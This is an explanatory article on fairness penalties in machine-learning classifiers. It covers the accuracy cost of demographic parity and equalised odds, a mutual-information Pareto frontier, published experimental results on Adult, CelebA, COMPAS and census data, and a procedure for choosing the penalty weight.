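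The smallest possible cost is easy to calculate. If a share $q_g$ of group $g$ is truly positive and the classifier accepts a share $r_g$, it must be wrong about at least $|r_g - q_g|$ of the group. With two groups and equal acceptance rates, the overall error is lowest when both rates equal the larger group's outcome rate, and it is then

$$p_{\text{small}}\,|q_A - q_B|,$$

where $p_{\text{small}}$ is the smaller group's share of the population. Women make up about a third of the Adult data, so any classifier with demographic parity is wrong about at least 6% of people. This is a floor on total errors. An ordinary model that already makes 15% errors may lose much less than six points.

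Demographic parity and equalised odds are also incompatible when outcome rates differ. Under equalised odds, the classifier accepts a share $t$ of the truly positive and a share $f$ of the truly negative in both groups, so the acceptance rates differ by

$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B)(t - f).$$

This is zero only if $t = f$, meaning the decision is unrelated to the outcome. Penalising both criteria heavily therefore pushes the model towards being useless.

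### The frontier between usefulness and equalised odds

Equalised odds can also reduce accuracy, because real predictors are imperfect. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 75% of group A and 25% of group B repay their loans. The bank knows each applicant's group and the result of a credit check that is right for 70% of people, whatever their group or outcome. A model that follows the check is right 70% of the time and satisfies equalised odds. A model that also uses the group can accept all of A and none of B. It is right 75% of the time, but its equalised-odds gaps are the largest possible.

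*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies this trade-off using two quantities. Usefulness, $u = I(\hat Y; Y)$, is the information the decision gives about the outcome. The violation, $v = I(\hat Y; G \mid Y)$, is the information it gives about the group once the outcome is known. In the example, the check alone gives $u = 0.082$ and $v = 0$, and the group-based rule gives $u = 0.131$ and $v = 0.562$. The frontier is the highest usefulness achievable at each permitted level of violation.

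The main theorem is that the frontier is concave if the bank may choose between models at random and the choice is revealed. Let $N$ be a coin flip that picks the first model with probability $w$. The coin is unrelated to outcomes and groups, so the chain rule gives

$$I(N,\hat Y; Y) = I(N;Y) + I(\hat Y;Y \mid N) = 0 + w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2,$$

and the same step gives $w v_1 + (1-w) v_2$ for the violation. The mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two models. Conversely, every randomised model is an average of deterministic ones, so it cannot lie outside the region that such lines fill. It follows that mixing at most two models can reach any point on the frontier or come as close to it as the bank likes.

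On a concave frontier, each further cut in the violation reduces usefulness by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size, which Xu describes as a non-decreasing marginal cost. The theorem applies to the best possible models, and the models that training finds can lie below the frontier in any pattern. The result also assumes that the coin used to mix two models is revealed. Mixing two models with opposite gaps then gives the average of their violations, although an auditor who saw only the decisions might find no gap.

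The theorem allows for fairness with no loss of usefulness, since a flat frontier is also concave. A second result gives conditions for a loss. It assumes that the inputs are independent of the group among people with the same outcome, as the credit check is, and that every outcome occurs in every group. Then the most useful model with zero violation is no better than the best model that ignores the group. Xu proves this by giving the model the same group value for everybody. If the model's decisions already satisfied equalised odds, this change does not alter the relation between decision and outcome. The first assumption is hard to meet in practice, because inputs such as postcode usually differ between groups even among people who repay.

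### Equalised odds in practice: fair draws, unfair decisions

Xu trains for equalised odds by penalising the conditional mutual information of the soft scores. The method divides the prediction loss and the penalty by the sizes of their gradients, so that neither dominates just because of its scale, and combines them with a weight between 0 and 1. In a test with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, the version without this scaling produced only models of low usefulness.

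Xu compared the method with several others on five datasets, using the same small neural network and five-fold cross-validation. The table shows some of the results for the new penalty. In these results, each decision is drawn at random, with the person's score as the probability of a yes. The gap is the average of the largest differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. The AUC here measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

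| Data | Penalty weight | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.713 | 0.798 |
| Adult, income | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.680 | 0.793 |
| Bank, subscriptions | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.865 | 0.914 |
| Bank, subscriptions | 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| CelebA, smiling | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.774 | 0.920 |
| CelebA, smiling | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.710 | 0.909 |
| CelebA, smiling | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.545 | 0.894 |

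In the last row, the model still ranks faces well, but its random draws are little better than a coin toss, so most scores must lie close to one half. The penalty has moved the scores closer together without removing the differences in ranking.

Thresholding the squeezed scores brings the gap back. On the COMPAS data, the model with a weight of 0.7 had a gap of 0.007 when decisions were drawn at random, but more than 0.05 after thresholding. The published results imply the second figure, because the only version that met the 0.05 limit with thresholded decisions had a weight of 1 and an accuracy of 0.502. On CelebA, too, only a model with a weight of 1 and an AUC of 0.5 had a gap below 0.02.

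On Adult, the method reached an accuracy of 0.791 with a thresholded gap of 0.031. A network without sex as an input reached 0.790 with a gap of 0.036, so the penalty added very little at this level of fairness. When the gap was limited to 0.02, the method's best accuracy was 0.751, about what a model gets by rejecting everyone.

Xu also reports that usefulness dropped steeply on the Bank data as the violation approached zero, but fell less and more steadily on Adult and COMPAS. Part of any such steep drop comes from measuring the violation in mutual information. Mutual information shrinks with the square of a small gap, so the curve would become infinitely steep at zero even if removing each percentage point of the gap reduced usefulness by the same amount.

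### Demographic parity in practice

Incremona and colleagues measured how their penalty affected accuracy and other kinds of fairness on two datasets. The first has 50,000 synthetic records with two sensitive attributes, which affect the outcome only through their correlation with two of the ten inputs. The second has 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census. The task there is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the sensitive attributes are sex and age. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing.

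They compared the penalty with training against an adversary and with three other methods: massaging, which changes some training labels; reweighting, which weights the records so that group and label look independent; and reject-option classification, which flips some decisions near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group.

| Method | Synthetic: nats | Synthetic: accuracy | Census: nats | Census: accuracy |
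|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0229 | 0.792 | 0.0126 | 0.796 |
| Penalty, weight 0.2 | 0.0150 | 0.789 | 0.0097 | 0.776 |
| Penalty, weight 0.7 | 0.0113 | 0.787 | 0.0083 | 0.758 |
| Penalty, weight 0.8 | 0.0107 | 0.774 | 0.0080 | 0.749 |
| Adversary, weight 0.8 | 0.0105 | 0.782 | 0.0096 | 0.765 |
| Massaging | 0.0135 | 0.774 | 0.0099 | 0.763 |
| Reweighting | 0.0127 | 0.771 | 0.0097 | 0.761 |
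| Reject-option | 0.0115 | 0.769 | 0.0096 | 0.759 |

At a weight of 0.7, the penalty halved mutual information on the synthetic data and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. With a transformer, a larger neural network, the same reduction lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. But mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the acceptance gaps between groups, so halving it shrinks the gaps by only about 30% if they all shrink in proportion. On the same assumption, the 23% reduction on the census data, which lowered accuracy by two points, corresponds to gaps about 12% smaller. Incremona and colleagues don't report the gaps themselves, so the actual reductions may differ.

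The paper's claim that the penalty consistently beats the alternatives is too strong. On the synthetic data, the adversary at a weight of 0.8 had lower mutual information and higher accuracy than the small network with the penalty at the same weight. On the census data, the penalty did better. The paper reports only one setting for each of the last three methods, but nine for the penalty. The favourable weight of 0.7 was also identified on the test set, so the result looks better than a developer should expect on new data.

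The results change in uneven steps as the penalty's weight increases. On the synthetic data, the small network had the same mutual information and accuracy, to four decimal places, at every weight from 0.2 to 0.6. A developer therefore cannot count on a small increase in weight to make the model slightly fairer. Weights close to 1, which Incremona and colleagues avoided, tend to make the model useless.

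Monnier and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy under a much stronger penalty. In their hair-colour experiment on CelebA, the penalty cut mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. By the same square-root rule, the gaps would be about 80% smaller, but one subgroup in these photographs is hundreds of times larger than another, so the small one could still have a large gap.

Their experiment with 20 groups on Adult gives a rough check on whether the cost rises as the summed gap shrinks.

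| Share of maximum weight | Accuracy | Summed gap | Accuracy lost per 0.1 of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 1.10 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.610 | 0.2 points |
| 0.75 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 1.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.191 | 1.1 points |

The first half of the reduction lowered accuracy only slightly, and the second half lowered it four to five times as much. This agrees in direction with the theorem on the frontier, though the theorem is about equalised odds and measures usefulness in nats.

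### Equalising accuracy can widen other gaps

Monnier and colleagues also tested how a penalty affects fairness criteria it leaves out. They trained a network on the Adult dataset with eight subgroups and penalised only the mutual information between subgroup and whether the prediction was correct. As they increased the penalty's weight, the differences in accuracy between all pairs of subgroups shrank towards zero. But the acceptance gaps barely improved, and the equal-opportunity gaps became substantially worse.

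The income figures for men and women show how this can happen. Suppose a model rejects all women, which is the right decision for about 89% of them. Of every 100 men, 30 have high incomes, and the model accepts 24 of these and five of the other 70. It makes 11 mistakes per 100 men, so it is right about 89% of men too. Accuracy is equal for the two groups, but the model accepts 80% of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women. The acceptance gap is 0.29, larger than the 0.19 of a perfect predictor.

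Incremona and colleagues acknowledge that their demographic-parity penalty does not guarantee equal opportunity or equalised odds. Starting from perfect predictions on the Adult dataset, a model can reach parity by accepting an extra 19 women in every 100. Equal opportunity still holds, but equalised odds does not, because the model accepts 21% of women without high incomes and no men without high incomes. If the model instead lowers the men's acceptance rate to 11%, it violates equal opportunity, because it rejects almost two thirds of high-earning men while still accepting every high-earning woman.

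Equal group rates are also weak evidence of how the model would treat the same person in another group. With the synthetic data, Incremona and colleagues could change a person's sensitive attributes and redraw the two inputs that depend on them. The decision differed between the two versions of a person 51% of the time without a penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.7, it differed 44% of the time for the small network and 30% for the transformer, although the two models had almost identical mutual information. Some decisions changed only because the inputs were redrawn at random, so these percentages are too high as measures of the sensitive attributes' influence.

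### The smaller group moves further

A penalty tends to equalise acceptance rates by moving the smaller group's rate towards the larger group's, because this makes fewer predictions worse than moving the larger group's rate would.

Suppose the inputs reveal nothing except the group, so the model gives each group a single score. Group A makes up 90% of applicants, of whom 60% repay, and group B makes up 10%, of whom 30% repay. Minimising the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the soft mutual information gives these scores:

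| Penalty weight | Score of group A | Score of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.434 |
| very large | 0.570 | 0.570 |

Group B's score moves nine times as far as group A's. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone in group B gets the same decision as group A, the majority, which here is an approval. If 40% of group A and 70% of group B repaid, the common score would be 0.43, and the bank would refuse group B even though its members repay more often than group A's.

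Giving the groups equal weight in the penalty, as Zheng and Li propose, does not solve this. The common score is still 0.57 because the prediction loss gives each person equal weight. If the prediction loss also weights the groups equally, the common score falls to 0.45, but predictions for the majority become less accurate.

One result on the Adult dataset suggests that real data can behave differently. Monnier and colleagues measured overall accuracy and the average accuracy across eight subgroups, counting each subgroup equally. Under a demographic-parity penalty, the subgroup average fell less than overall accuracy, so the larger subgroups must have lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. This doesn't show which groups' acceptance rates changed, but a developer can find out by comparing each group's rate before and after adding the penalty.

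### Is accuracy the right yardstick?

Monnier and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is acceptable, or even desirable, when the data are biased. If a model corrects a bias, its predictions will differ from the labels that contain it, and those differences will count as errors when the model is tested.

When the training labels are biased, a demographic-parity constraint can make a model better at identifying who is qualified. Suppose an employer's two groups of applicants are the same size, half of each group is qualified, and the inputs show exactly who is. Past supervisors gave bad ratings to 60% of the qualified people in group B. An ordinary model trained on the ratings accepts the qualified members of A and rejects all of B, because even qualified members of B had only a 40% chance of a good rating. With the constraint, the best model accepts the qualified members of both groups.

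| Model | Agreement with the ratings | Correct about who is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 75% |
| With demographic parity | 85% | 100% |

Measured accuracy falls by five points, while true accuracy rises by 25. But the same data could arise if the ratings were correct and the inputs were simply less reliable for group B, in which case the loss of five points would be real. Accuracy on the recorded labels is the same in both situations, so the employer cannot use it to tell which one applies. The employer could find out by having some of the rated people independently reassessed.

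*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) analyses when training on biased data with a demographic-parity constraint recovers the best classifier for the unbiased data. The argument assumes that this best classifier already accepts both groups at equal rates, and that nobody's true probability of a positive outcome lies in a band around one half. If the biased data then lower the cut-off for one group and raise it for the other, the first group's acceptance rate cannot fall and the second's cannot rise. The rates can therefore be equal only if every decision matches the best classifier's. If true outcome rates differ so that the best classifier accepts the groups at different rates, the constraint cannot recover it.

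The reply is weak for most of the experiments above. A known formula generated the synthetic labels without using the sensitive attributes. The Adult labels are reported incomes, which may reflect an unjust labour market but are not a supervisor's opinion of who deserves more. For hair colour, demographic parity forces mistakes whenever the men and women in the photographs differ in hair colour. The reply is stronger for COMPAS, because records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest.

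### Choosing the penalty weight

No weight is right for every dataset, so developers train a series of models and compare them on held-out data:

1. Train without a penalty, then with perhaps ten weights spread over several powers of ten. Repeat each with a few random seeds, since a single run can be misleading.
2. Apply the real threshold to a validation set and record the accuracy, each group's acceptance rate and the largest gap. Record the gaps for the other criteria that matter as well.
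3. Discard any model that another beats on both accuracy and the chosen gap. Also discard models that do no better than giving everyone the same answer.
4. Pick the most accurate model that meets the required limit on the gap, and measure it once on a separate test set.

The training curve is a poor substitute for measuring fairness on the test decisions. In Incremona and colleagues' small network, a weight of 0.66 reduced the penalty by about 79% in training and raised the prediction loss by 13%. On the test decisions, mutual information fell by only 51%, even at a slightly higher weight of 0.7. A developer who chose the weight from the training curve would have expected much fairer decisions than the network made.

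Developers often look for a knee, the point after which further gains in fairness reduce usefulness much more. Its position depends on whether they plot mutual information or the gap, so a limit on the gap is a firmer basis for choosing where to stop. Where no limit exists, Xu suggests a quick estimate of how much usefulness is lost to equalised odds. The developer trains one model with the group as an input and one without, then divides the difference in usefulness by the difference in violation. If both models are close to the frontier, any further reduction in violation will lose at least this much usefulness per nat, because the marginal loss cannot fall as the violation shrinks.
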